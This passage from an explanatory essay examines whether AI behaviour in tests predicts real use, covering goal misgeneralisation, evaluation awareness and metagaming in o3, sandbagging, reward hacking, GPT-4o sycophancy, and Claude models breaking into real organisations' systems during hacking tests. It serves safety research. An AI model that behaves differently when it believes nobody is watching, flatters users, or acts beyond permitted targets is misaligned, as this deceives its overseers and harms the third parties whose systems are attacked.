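where all the probabilities come from training. The left side is A's known lead, and the right side is the share of cases the agent has never seen in the new condition. If 90% of training patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates, the lead would have been 45 points against an unseen share of 10%, and the observer could have been sure that the AI would choose A. As with the bounds for ordinary tests, prediction works better when the new condition was already common.

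If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however long the training record is. Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The lower limit on A's estimated lead falls from −40 to −55 points if the AI's internal model can be slightly wrong about the training environment (by a total variation distance of up to 0.1). It falls to −64 if the AI pursues a substitute for the patient's health that counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good. If nothing is known about how the AI's goal relates to the measured one, the limit is −100 and past behaviour doesn't narrow the prediction. Training in several environments makes prediction easier.

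The developer doesn't know whether the coding assistant's goal is to help or to score well, and also doesn't know what effect it expects a particular command to have on a live database.

### Counting the goals that fit

Some people have tried to show that a bad goal is probable, not just possible, by counting goals. Only a few goals amount to what the developer intended, but a model with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to behave well in training, so that the developer deploys it unchanged. They argue that if most of the goals that fit training are bad, a capable model probably has a bad one.

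In a 2024 essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this reasoning because a similar count would prove that neural networks can't learn. For example, a network might be trained on ten of a task's 20 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. There are 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one is completely right. If all were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance on new inputs. Real networks often do much better because the learning process strongly favours some solutions. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting possible goals gives no evidence that a network will have a bad one. They also doubted that a network has a separate internal goal that training selects from a list of possible goals.

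Critics replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's parameters. Many more settings implement simple rules than complicated ones, so counting them correctly predicts that networks often generalise well. Bad goals might still be likely by that count if many of them are simple. A more modest reply was that when many kinds of goal lead to the same good behaviour in training, people should take the bad ones seriously until they have a reason to rule them out.

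Suppose one intended goal and N unintended goals fit training equally well, and the learning process favours the intended goal over each of the others by a factor k. The probability that the model learns the intended goal is then k/(k + N). With 1,000 unintended goals, this is 0.1% if k is 1 and 91% if k is 10,000. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that N means little without k. N is also somewhat arbitrary, since "make paperclips" and "make steel paperclips" could count as one goal or two.

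But the success of ordinary learning shows only that networks do well on new inputs of the same kind. The agent in the coin game did that too, despite having learned the wrong goal, so this success doesn't show that k is large for intended goals. To estimate k, researchers have to study which goal training favours when several fit the training data.

### Predicting an agent's goals from its training stages

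Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran the most direct test of this kind. They trained 298 agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Some agents had one training stage and others had two, with a different object in each. In some stages the maze also contained a distractor object that earned no reward. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first, if either, across 100 attempts.

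Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet most agents chose coherently. Brown and Young used three quarters of each agent's comparisons to give every object a score for that agent. The scores predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining comparisons, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Agents that were later trained on a different goal kept some attraction to features of their first one.

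The prediction method uses a description of each stage's objects. It gives an object with features φ the value

v = φ · Sw,

where w is a list of ten numbers that training changes, and S measures how quickly the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. Given objects a and b, the agent should reach a with probability

exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1).

The 1 stands for reaching neither object. The method simulates training by raising the value of each stage's goal towards a fixed target.

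A simplified example shows why the order matters. Suppose the target is 2, all features start at zero, and the network learns them equally fast without confusing them. An agent that trains on a red diamond ends up with a value of 1 for red and 1 for diamonds. If it then trains on a red cross, that goal starts with a value of 1 because it is red. Training splits the remaining 1 equally between the two features, so red rises to 1.5 and crosses reach only 0.5. In a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the formula predicts that the agent will reach the diamond about 51% of the time and the cross 31% of the time, although it last trained on a cross. The agent learned less about crosses because it already valued red, and Brown and Young found this effect in their real agents.

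To test the method, they fitted its 57 adjustable numbers on three quarters of the training histories and predicted the rest. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly.

| Method | Average error on new training histories |
|---|---:|
| Give all three outcomes equal probability | 0.368 |
| Use only the last training stage | 0.207 |
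| Use all stages but ignore their order | 0.155 |
| Use all stages in order | 0.153 |

When Brown and Young instead fitted a separate score for every object to each agent's observed choices, the error was 0.092, the lowest possible for any method that predicts choices from fixed scores. On the full set of data, their method closed about 78% of the gap between the error from equal probabilities and that limit. When they fitted their method only on agents with one training stage, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

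The method made almost no use of the order of the stages, even though order clearly affected some agents. It identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, but this figure is somewhat inflated because Brown and Young tested the method on the data they had used to fit it. When they left out the probability of reaching neither object, the figure was 79.0%, compared with 71.7% for the method that used only the last stage.

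This is good evidence that training history can predict behaviour that training didn't specify. But the method also relied on data about how other agents behaved with the same pairs of objects, because Brown and Young held back some agents but no environments. They also knew that only colour and shape could matter, whereas nobody has a comparable list of the features that determine whether a coding assistant will edit a test. All the agents used the same small type of network, and each came from a single random seed.

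### Predicting the side effects of training a language model

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, attempted something similar with language models. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and caring about the user, and tried to strengthen each one in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the version of it that has not had training as an assistant, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods, though not every method on every model:

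- giving the model an instruction
- showing it eight examples in the prompt
- fine-tuning it on 50 example answers
- rewarding it for the trait through reinforcement learning

They then measured how far each model's other traits had changed, which they call spillover.

Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the team standardised the scores. The typical side effect on other traits was about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait. In 10 of the 72 fine-tuning runs meant to strengthen a trait, the trait rose little or not at all, and the team excluded these runs.

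The team compared several ways of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for guessing:

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the observed side effects |
|---|---:|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
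| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

If the changes followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 would mean ordering two randomly chosen changes correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.71 would mean about 76%.

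Claude Opus 5.5's result is the closest to what a developer could achieve by thinking about the training. Claude could read the definitions of the traits, the test questions and the grading instructions, but not the results. In separate runs, the team either told it to assume one of several theories of how models generalise or let it choose its own approach. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.35, and no theory did clearly better than letting Claude choose.

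The best prediction came from repeating the experiment on different models, so it is better evidence that the results are stable across models than that anyone can work them out from the training objective. Still, it suggests that before training a large model in a new way, a developer can apply the same training to other models and measure the side effects. Hunter and colleagues used only three models, two of them closely related, so this method may work less well for a frontier model with a very different history.

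The average side effects of training on other traits predicted behaviour as well as instructing the model to show the target trait did. Much of the predictable change therefore had little to do with the purpose of the training. Fine-tuning pushed Qwen3.5-9B back towards its earlier version, making it more willing to comply with harmful requests and less caring towards users. A developer who considered only the content of the new examples would miss this shift.

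Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard units, and more punitive, by an average of 0.62. It also made them less caring towards users on average. The prediction from human psychology had the wrong sign for each of these effects. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient increased its concern for self-preservation by 1.10 units. Training on confidence made the models less agreeable by 2.2 units on average, whereas the prediction from human psychology was almost no change.

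The effect of training for trait A on trait B also did not reliably predict the effect of training for B on A. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.18 for fine-tuning, although it reached 0.56 for reinforcement learning. Training a model to seek power and measuring what else changes is therefore a poor way to find out which harmless-looking examples would increase power-seeking.

These results cover written answers to test questions, not what an agent does with real tools. Each combination of trait, method and model had only one training run. Some traits overlap, so part of the spillover may not involve new conditions. The example answers may also have conveyed more than the target trait. Still, the team's advice to repeat safety tests after any fine-tuning seems sensible.

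### Selected behaviour and selected characters

Two frameworks give different reasons to expect one kind of generalisation over another. The behavioural selection model treats a trained system as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning anything inside it that drives its choices. Patterns that lead to well-rewarded actions in training are more likely to survive into deployment. To predict a system's motives, researchers trace how a pattern's actions lead to reward and how reward leads to influence in deployment, then identify the patterns that do most to cause their own survival.

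Several kinds of pattern can pass this test. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A schemer wants long-term power for some other purpose and behaves well in training because this helps it reach deployment. A kludge is a bundle of separate habits and preferences that training happened to reward. If one behaviour earns the most reward, all of them will adopt it in training, like the three motives in the table.

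The framework prevents a developer from inferring too much from reward hacking. Suppose the coding assistant writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The developer can't tell from this alone whether the cause is a general desire for reward or a habit specific to programming tests. If it's a general desire for reward, a more capable version may find other ways to get reward, including manipulating the people who assign it. If it's a habit, the assistant is much less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy elsewhere.

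*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) describes a different way to predict behaviour from training. While a language model learns to predict human text, it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, a developer asks what sort of character would give the answer in it, and expects the Assistant to become more like that character.

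This explains some results that a narrow reading of the objective would not predict. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in a customer's code is more likely to be malicious in other ways than someone who writes the same code for a class, which would explain the pattern Betley and colleagues found. The framework also fits an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, though they had never shown it an example of this.

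Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that the internal features representing deceit or sarcasm in human characters are often active when the Assistant shows the same trait, and that strengthening these features changes its behaviour. This is stronger support than a plausible explanation of past results, because researchers can test the supposed cause by changing it.

The two frameworks are partly compatible. In the mixtures that Barzdukas and colleagues built, reward strengthened successful policies, and the starting weights determined which of several equally successful policies prevailed. In a real model, characters from human text could supply the starting weights. A developer might expect diligent helpfulness to prevail when it earns full reward, since human text contains many diligent helpers. But if cheating earns more, reward may strengthen a less pleasant character, or a habit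 that belongs to no recognisable character.

It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour its Assistant character explains. On one extreme view, the underlying network only simulates characters, and all goals belong to them. On the opposite view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant when doing so serves those goals. Between these extremes, training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters to achieve something none of them wants, such as keeping users engaged.

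In one of Anthropic's experiments, a user's message said Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In a larger set of such messages, the version without assistant training gave both outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how complete the persona model is.

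Hunter and colleagues consider the persona model directionally correct but far from complete. As it predicts, traits that go together in people partly go together in language models. But the side effects of strengthening a trait depended on whether the team used examples or rewards, and the persona model doesn't explain why. Cooperation fits it especially poorly, since most people would expect a more cooperative character to care more about its users.

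Both frameworks may become less accurate as developers change how they train models. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could give models goals that don't come from any character, although they saw no clear loss of accuracy during 2025, when such training grew substantially. Supporters of the behavioural selection model acknowledge that it leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might lead an AI to revise its own aims and could be the main source of its motives. Selection in the distant past explains some of what people want, but culture explains much of the rest. Similarly, an AI that keeps memories between tasks and exchanges messages with other copies of itself could develop motives during deployment that no record of its training would reveal.

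## Whether behaviour in a safe test carries over to consequential use

The developer of the coding assistant may still not know how it will behave once it can cause serious damage, and can't find out by letting it try. A test must keep an untrusted model from doing serious harm, but in real use the model may be able to do it. Some safety researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift and regard it as a fundamental limit on how realistic a test can be.

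### Why even a realistic test differs from real use

The first of the argument's three premises is that an acceptable test limits the harm a model can do. If the developer fears that the assistant might deliberately destroy a hospital's records, it can't test this by giving the assistant the password to the live records, because failing the test would mean destroying them. The developer has to use a copy of the records in a sealed-off environment.

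The second premise is that the developer can't keep all these limits after release without making the assistant much less useful. An assistant that repairs live systems has to be able to change them, so it can also damage them.

The third premise is that a capable model might detect whether its actions can have serious consequences, and behave differently when they can. It might need to recognise only a few real opportunities, not classify every situation correctly. If all three premises are true, good behaviour in tests is reassuring only when the model can't recognise such opportunities or wouldn't exploit them.

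Real conversations, real code and convincing tool results can remove many of the differences between a test and real use, but they don't give the model real power. A clean test record therefore gives no upper bound on failures that occur only when the model has real power.

The third premise is the least certain, because a test and real use can differ in their consequences without differing in anything the model can observe. If a copied database returns exactly the same text as the original, the model has the same chance of deleting either. Such copies are harder to make when the model has more power. To test a week of work with open internet access, real colleagues and hundreds of outside services, an evaluator would have to imitate all of them convincingly, and the model might check some facts more easily than the evaluator could fake them. Researchers still lack a good list of the differences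 between tests and real use that a model can reliably detect.

The move from testing to consequential use can also be gradual. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first released to a limited group of its own staff. Staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Releasing a model in stages provides evidence from more consequential conditions while limiting the damage, but even the last stage before full release has restrictions that full release removes.

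### Measuring awareness before release

Before a new model is released, there is no record of its behaviour in real use, so a developer can't compare that with its test behaviour to find out whether it can tell the two apart. The developer could compare an ordinary test with a simulated deployment, but both have to be safe, so both are tests. A model that recognised both as tests might behave identically in them. The developer would then wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell tests from real use, and might trust the test results for that reason.

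Researchers can probe a model's internal activity and monitor its written reasoning without relying on its final behaviour. But they still need data from real use to check that these tools measure what they are meant to. A probe might distinguish tests from an older model's conversations by their format, which would reveal little about whether the new model would recognise a consequential situation. The developer can also ask the model to guess whether an input is a test, but has to be sure that the model is trying to guess correctly.

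Evaluators could make the pretend deployment easier to distinguish from a test than a real deployment would be. If the model can't tell the pretend deployment from a test, it should also be unable to recognise a real one. This reasoning is sound, but it requires knowing how hard a real deployment is to recognise, and one overlooked clue could make that trivial.

A simple solution also seems unlikely, because a reliable measure of realism would let developers solve a large part of the alignment problem. A developer could use it to improve its tests until the model couldn't distinguish them from real use, then train away any recognisable misconduct the tests revealed.

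### Inferring motives from safe situations

A broader version of the argument concerns motives, and it applies even if a model never suspects a test. Developers infer a model's motives mostly from its behaviour, which they can observe only in situations that are safe to create. The extreme case is an AI system with a real chance of taking control away from people. Nobody can safely offer it that chance to see whether it declines, so developers would have to predict its choice correctly the first time, based on its behaviour in other situations.

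The agent that ran past the coin failed in this way without recognising anything about its training. A coding assistant could similarly have a preference for finishing tasks, which is harmless as long as the tasks are small. Reading the assistant's motives directly would help, but the developer would still have to predict what those motives would lead it to do in a new situation.

The same problem arises with people. A cautious society would want to know that someone would refuse absolute power before giving them the chance to seize it, but it couldn't safely test this. The record of people who have had such power is mixed at best. Societies do rely on conscience to prevent ordinary crime, but they can survive when it occasionally fails.

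This argument shows that developers need good behaviour to generalise from safe situations to dangerous ones, but not that it will fail to do so. Nobody yet knows whether neural networks generalise in this way. Claiming that failure is likely would require further evidence about which motives training tends to produce. The maze experiments suggest that such evidence can be obtained, since training histories helped to predict choices that training had left open.

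Simulated opportunities for serious misconduct can also provide some evidence, even if most of them look fake to the assistant. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant would misbehave whenever it believed an opportunity was real, and a 90% chance that it never would. If the assistant doesn't believe any of the simulations are real, a clean record leaves these figures unchanged. But if each simulation independently has a 1% chance of convincing it, an assistant that would misbehave has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 of them. A clean record then lowers the 10% to about 0.5%.

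This calculation requires the convincing simulations to include the kind of opportunity that matters. Estimating the figure of one in 100 from the model's own behaviour also raises the problem of measuring awareness. If a simulation reveals misconduct, training against that misconduct might improve the model's motives, or only its ability to recognise simulations.

### Using human experts to check the tests

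Proponents of the safe-to-dangerous argument have suggested a partial remedy, in which trusted human experts take the model's place. The experts work in some environments that resemble the tests and others that have the dangers of real use, with working coding tools, access to a computing cluster and the open internet. They aren't told which kind they are in, and must judge from evidence such as whether tool results are realistic. If they can't tell the two kinds apart, a model of roughly human expert ability probably can't either.

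Language models may be better than people at interpreting evidence, which is a separate skill from finding it. They can sometimes infer surprising facts about where a text came from. To allow for this, developers could record the experts' sessions, label each one as a test or a deployment, and train the untrusted model to classify them. Proponents consider this safe because the model only reads records and takes no actions, and they think a model of this ability probably couldn't deliberately resist such training. The developer should then try the classifier on kinds of test that its training data didn't include.

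The experts choose where to look, but they lack the model's unusual ability to draw inferences. A model might notice a faint clue early and investigate it. The experts would miss that clue, so the classifier would never see what the investigation revealed. Proponents acknowledge this weakness and have no strong evidence about whether current models can exploit it.

Other differences make the experts' task easier than the model's. People notice how long a reply takes, and they may know that some software went out of date yesterday, which a model trained months ago couldn't know. These advantages can make a test look less realistic to the experts than to the model, which is the safer kind of error.

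The experiment would be expensive, so developers could start with cheaper checks. A classifier that reads only the opening instructions can filter out obviously artificial tests at no risk. Records from a weaker model already in use add information about tools and surroundings. Both could miss clues that a stronger model would find.

The number of trials also matters. Suppose the experts compare 100 pairs of environments and choose correctly 50 times, as expected from guessing. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 40% to 60%. If they recognised the real deployment with certainty in a fraction q of pairs and guessed in the rest, their accuracy would be (1 + q)/2. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to q = 20%, so this result can't rule out that the real deployment is clearly recognisable in one pair out of five.

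A more serious objection is that in a high-stakes setting a model may need only one real opportunity to cause serious harm. Among a billion uses, some may look more authentic than anything a test could imitate. Even if experts examined 3,000 random samples of real use and couldn't confidently identify any as real, the rule of three means that the rate of recognisable cases could still be as high as one in 1,000, or a million in a billion. This objection seems strongest for a widely used product and weaker for an agent that a company runs internally a few thousand times in similar surroundings.

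The remedy also doesn't extend to systems far beyond human ability, which proponents expect to recognise tests. Even in a human-level model, it wouldn't rule out other causes of misconduct. If the model behaves more like a simulator of many characters than like one agent with stable aims, a bad character could appear after release with no warning in any test. Proponents mainly hope to identify models trustworthy enough to monitor other models, because the alternative might be having people review every action.

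### How training led a model to reason about its graders

Released models provide some evidence about what happens when a model thinks about evaluation. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tracked metagaming during part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This part used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training.

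During training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability. Metagaming in general rose in both kinds of test, and longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In one environment where the amount the model wrote stayed roughly constant, metagaming still rose steadily.

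Incentives affected how often the model reasoned about evaluation. In another environment, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. This reasoning became much more common over training. When OpenAI reversed the rule, so that a low score would prevent deployment, there was no comparable increase.

Later training had very different effects in different tests:

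| Test | Metagaming before later training | Metagaming in released o3 | Misconduct before later training | Misconduct in released o3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whether the model falsifies a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Whether it deliberately does badly on questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the log result looked like a success because the model had learned to act well for good reasons or because it had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. In a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

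Metagaming also occurs in real use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These rates aren't comparable because the samples came from different models. Both rates count only reasoning that a model wrote down.

In the study, metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. A model can recognise that someone is grading it and still be wrong about what earns a good grade. Schoen and Nitishinskaya worry that a model might behave well only because it thinks someone is checking, and so might not behave well when it believes nobody is monitoring its work. Their data show that models reason about oversight, but not how much of their good behaviour depends on it.

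### When models behave worse in tests

A later OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how often six models made the right choice in a test and in comparable decisions from anonymised records of Codex's real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they encounter during long tasks.

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The rates for real use are much higher than the 0.12% that Williams and colleagues found for metagaming in ordinary chat, perhaps partly because Hsu and Arnesen selected situations containing warnings, which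 can resemble tests.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Overall, they made the right choice in 46.1% of test attempts. The rate was 61.3% when a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its working material. The mistake is understandable, because a warning in a file can look like an instruction from an outsider, and a model might ignore it to show that it can't be manipulated.

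These figures alone don't establish a cause, since difficult cases could lead to both wrong guesses and wrong choices. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective substantially raised the model's success rate, and naming the wrong one lowered it. Beliefs about the objective can therefore change behaviour, but they may not explain the whole gap. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the experiment included only six models.

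A calculation with invented figures shows how a model's awareness of being tested can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a model respects 60% of warnings in real use, and the same share in a test it doesn't recognise. When it does recognise a test, it guesses the test's purpose, and respects 80% of warnings if the guess is right and 20% if it is wrong. It recognises 70% of test cases. If 90% of its guesses are right, it scores about 70% overall, which is better than its behaviour in real use. If only 30% are right, it scores about 45%, which is worse. The model recognises the test equally often in both cases, so a developer can't correct the score from that rate alone.

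OpenAI notes that models with better test scores still tended to respect warnings more often in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though it was a poor estimate of how often they would respect warnings. But the gap between test scores and real use varied by 27.2 points between models, enough to reverse a close ranking. For example, a model that scores 50% on the test and has the smallest gap would respect warnings about 60% of the time in real use, while one that scores 45% and has the largest gap would respect them about 82% of the time.

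Other experiments gave conflicting results on how awareness of a test affects behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem found that strengthening or weakening this awareness changed behaviour in different directions in different models. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mentioned a test often behaved more safely. Knecht and colleagues added or removed mentions of a test in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers.

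Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues in which a model behaved much worse when it was being graded. The team trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find, where the model learned to cheat. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, the model did no worse than the normal version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the team could get it to agree to such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. A test with an obvious grader would therefore overstate how badly this model behaves in ordinary use, but a test without a grader would not reveal the fault.

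None of these experiments tests the safe-to-dangerous argument at high stakes. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use only because OpenAI had already deployed the models, and a model that encounters a warning in a coding task can rarely cause a catastrophe. Their result is good evidence against assuming that models always behave better in tests, but it isn't a reason to expect the same difference between tests and real use when a model has far more power.

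### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies have to decide whether a model is safe enough despite these uncertainties. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of what the models did in controlled tests designed to provoke misconduct. In one test, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

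Anthropic acknowledged that such evidence has limits. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may understand better how people monitor them. Anthropic has built more realistic scenarios from records of its own internal work, but it concedes that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect, so it also relies on other lines of argument.

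METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the report. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's method but affirmed that the risk is low.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would probably have given the same result for a more dangerous model, the result is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

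*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. Even then, an argument from limited ability might be available, because it doesn't require good behaviour to carry over from tests. If a model couldn't carry out a serious attack, its motives would matter much less.

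That argument has its own weakness, since a model might deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities, a possibility Anthropic's report considers. The argument also weakens as models improve, so evaluators would have to reassess it for each more capable model.

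## What real use has revealed that tests missed

A few incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare what the developer had tested with what went wrong. Some happened in products customers were using, and others in tests that had an unintended connection to the outside world.

### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

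OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before release. It ran fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. It then gave the update to a small number of customers and looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The results were generally good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the customers in the trial liked it.

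The inputs in that trial were about as representative as test inputs can be, since they came from real people using the real product. OpenAI missed the sycophancy because none of its release tests measured it, so a larger trial of the same kind would not have helped. It might even have made OpenAI more confident in the update, because people often like a model that agrees with them. An open-ended audit, like the one that later found calculator hacking in simulated conversations, would have had a better chance of catching it.

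Training had a similar weakness. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If a developer both trains and tests a model on users' approval, a model that has learned to win approval in the wrong way will pass. Knowing the training objective could have helped, because ratings can favour agreement, and that was a reason to test for sycophancy before release. It would have been harder to predict how sycophantic the model would become, since each change had looked beneficial by itself and the trouble seems to have come from combining them.

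OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, which made sycophancy more harmful. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

### Hacking tests that reached real organisations

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. The models also ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released products.

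- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all of them probably run by security companies that scan new packages, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter a live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. It attacked the same company in four separate runs.
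- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to give up eight times. A fault in the test software prevented this, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

Anthropic audits all its models before release, but it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave signs of being both simulated and real and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. Nobody had chosen these conditions to make the models fail. Running the old audits a thousand times more often would probably not have revealed the problem.

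### Acting on a false belief about being tested

By September 2026, Anthropic had decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. When it first reported three of the incidents that July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, taking roughly the view that the models were excused because they seemed to believe they were in a simulation.

Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it and did so 27% of the time. But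 in the other 72% of its actions, it described the results as part of the simulation, which suggests that its earlier choices had biased how it read them.

Anthropic then edited the record at the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and sampled new continuations. When the edited record contained stronger signs that the system was real, the share of continuations that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When the record stated unambiguously that the connection led to the public internet, the model stopped publishing the package by the original route.

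Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, often claiming permission to enter the system of a company it recognised as real. When Anthropic paused the transcript to ask, the model said the company was real in 89% of its answers and that it had permission in 75%. In resampled continuations, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding proof that the company was real hardly changed this rate. A notice that access was forbidden lowered it to about 23%, and most of those cases involved only harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator lowered it to zero. A developer who tested only whether the model could recognise real systems would have missed this mistake.

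The research model's decision to stop looked encouraging in July, but when Anthropic replayed the record from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of backing off, the model would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. One good outcome in an incident is weak evidence of how a model tends to behave, just as one pass in a test is.

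These replays have a weakness because they start from a record of the model already misbehaving, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the hacking exercise from scratch. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The models did this only after describing at least part of the situation as fake, and in these runs they were right. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke them, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

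Knowing that a situation is real does not ensure that a model will behave safely. In Anthropic's 2025 research on simulated blackmail, Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test. A model can also be wrong about which it is in. When Anthropic replayed the part of the record in which the research model examined its surroundings, the model wrongly decided 75% of the time that the internet was simulated. Anthropic suspects that models tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

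This complicates efforts to make tests more realistic. If a model can't distinguish tests from real use, it may sometimes mistake real use for a test. Behaviour that a developer would excuse in an obvious simulation is then evidence of what the model could do in deployment.

### What the training history could have told

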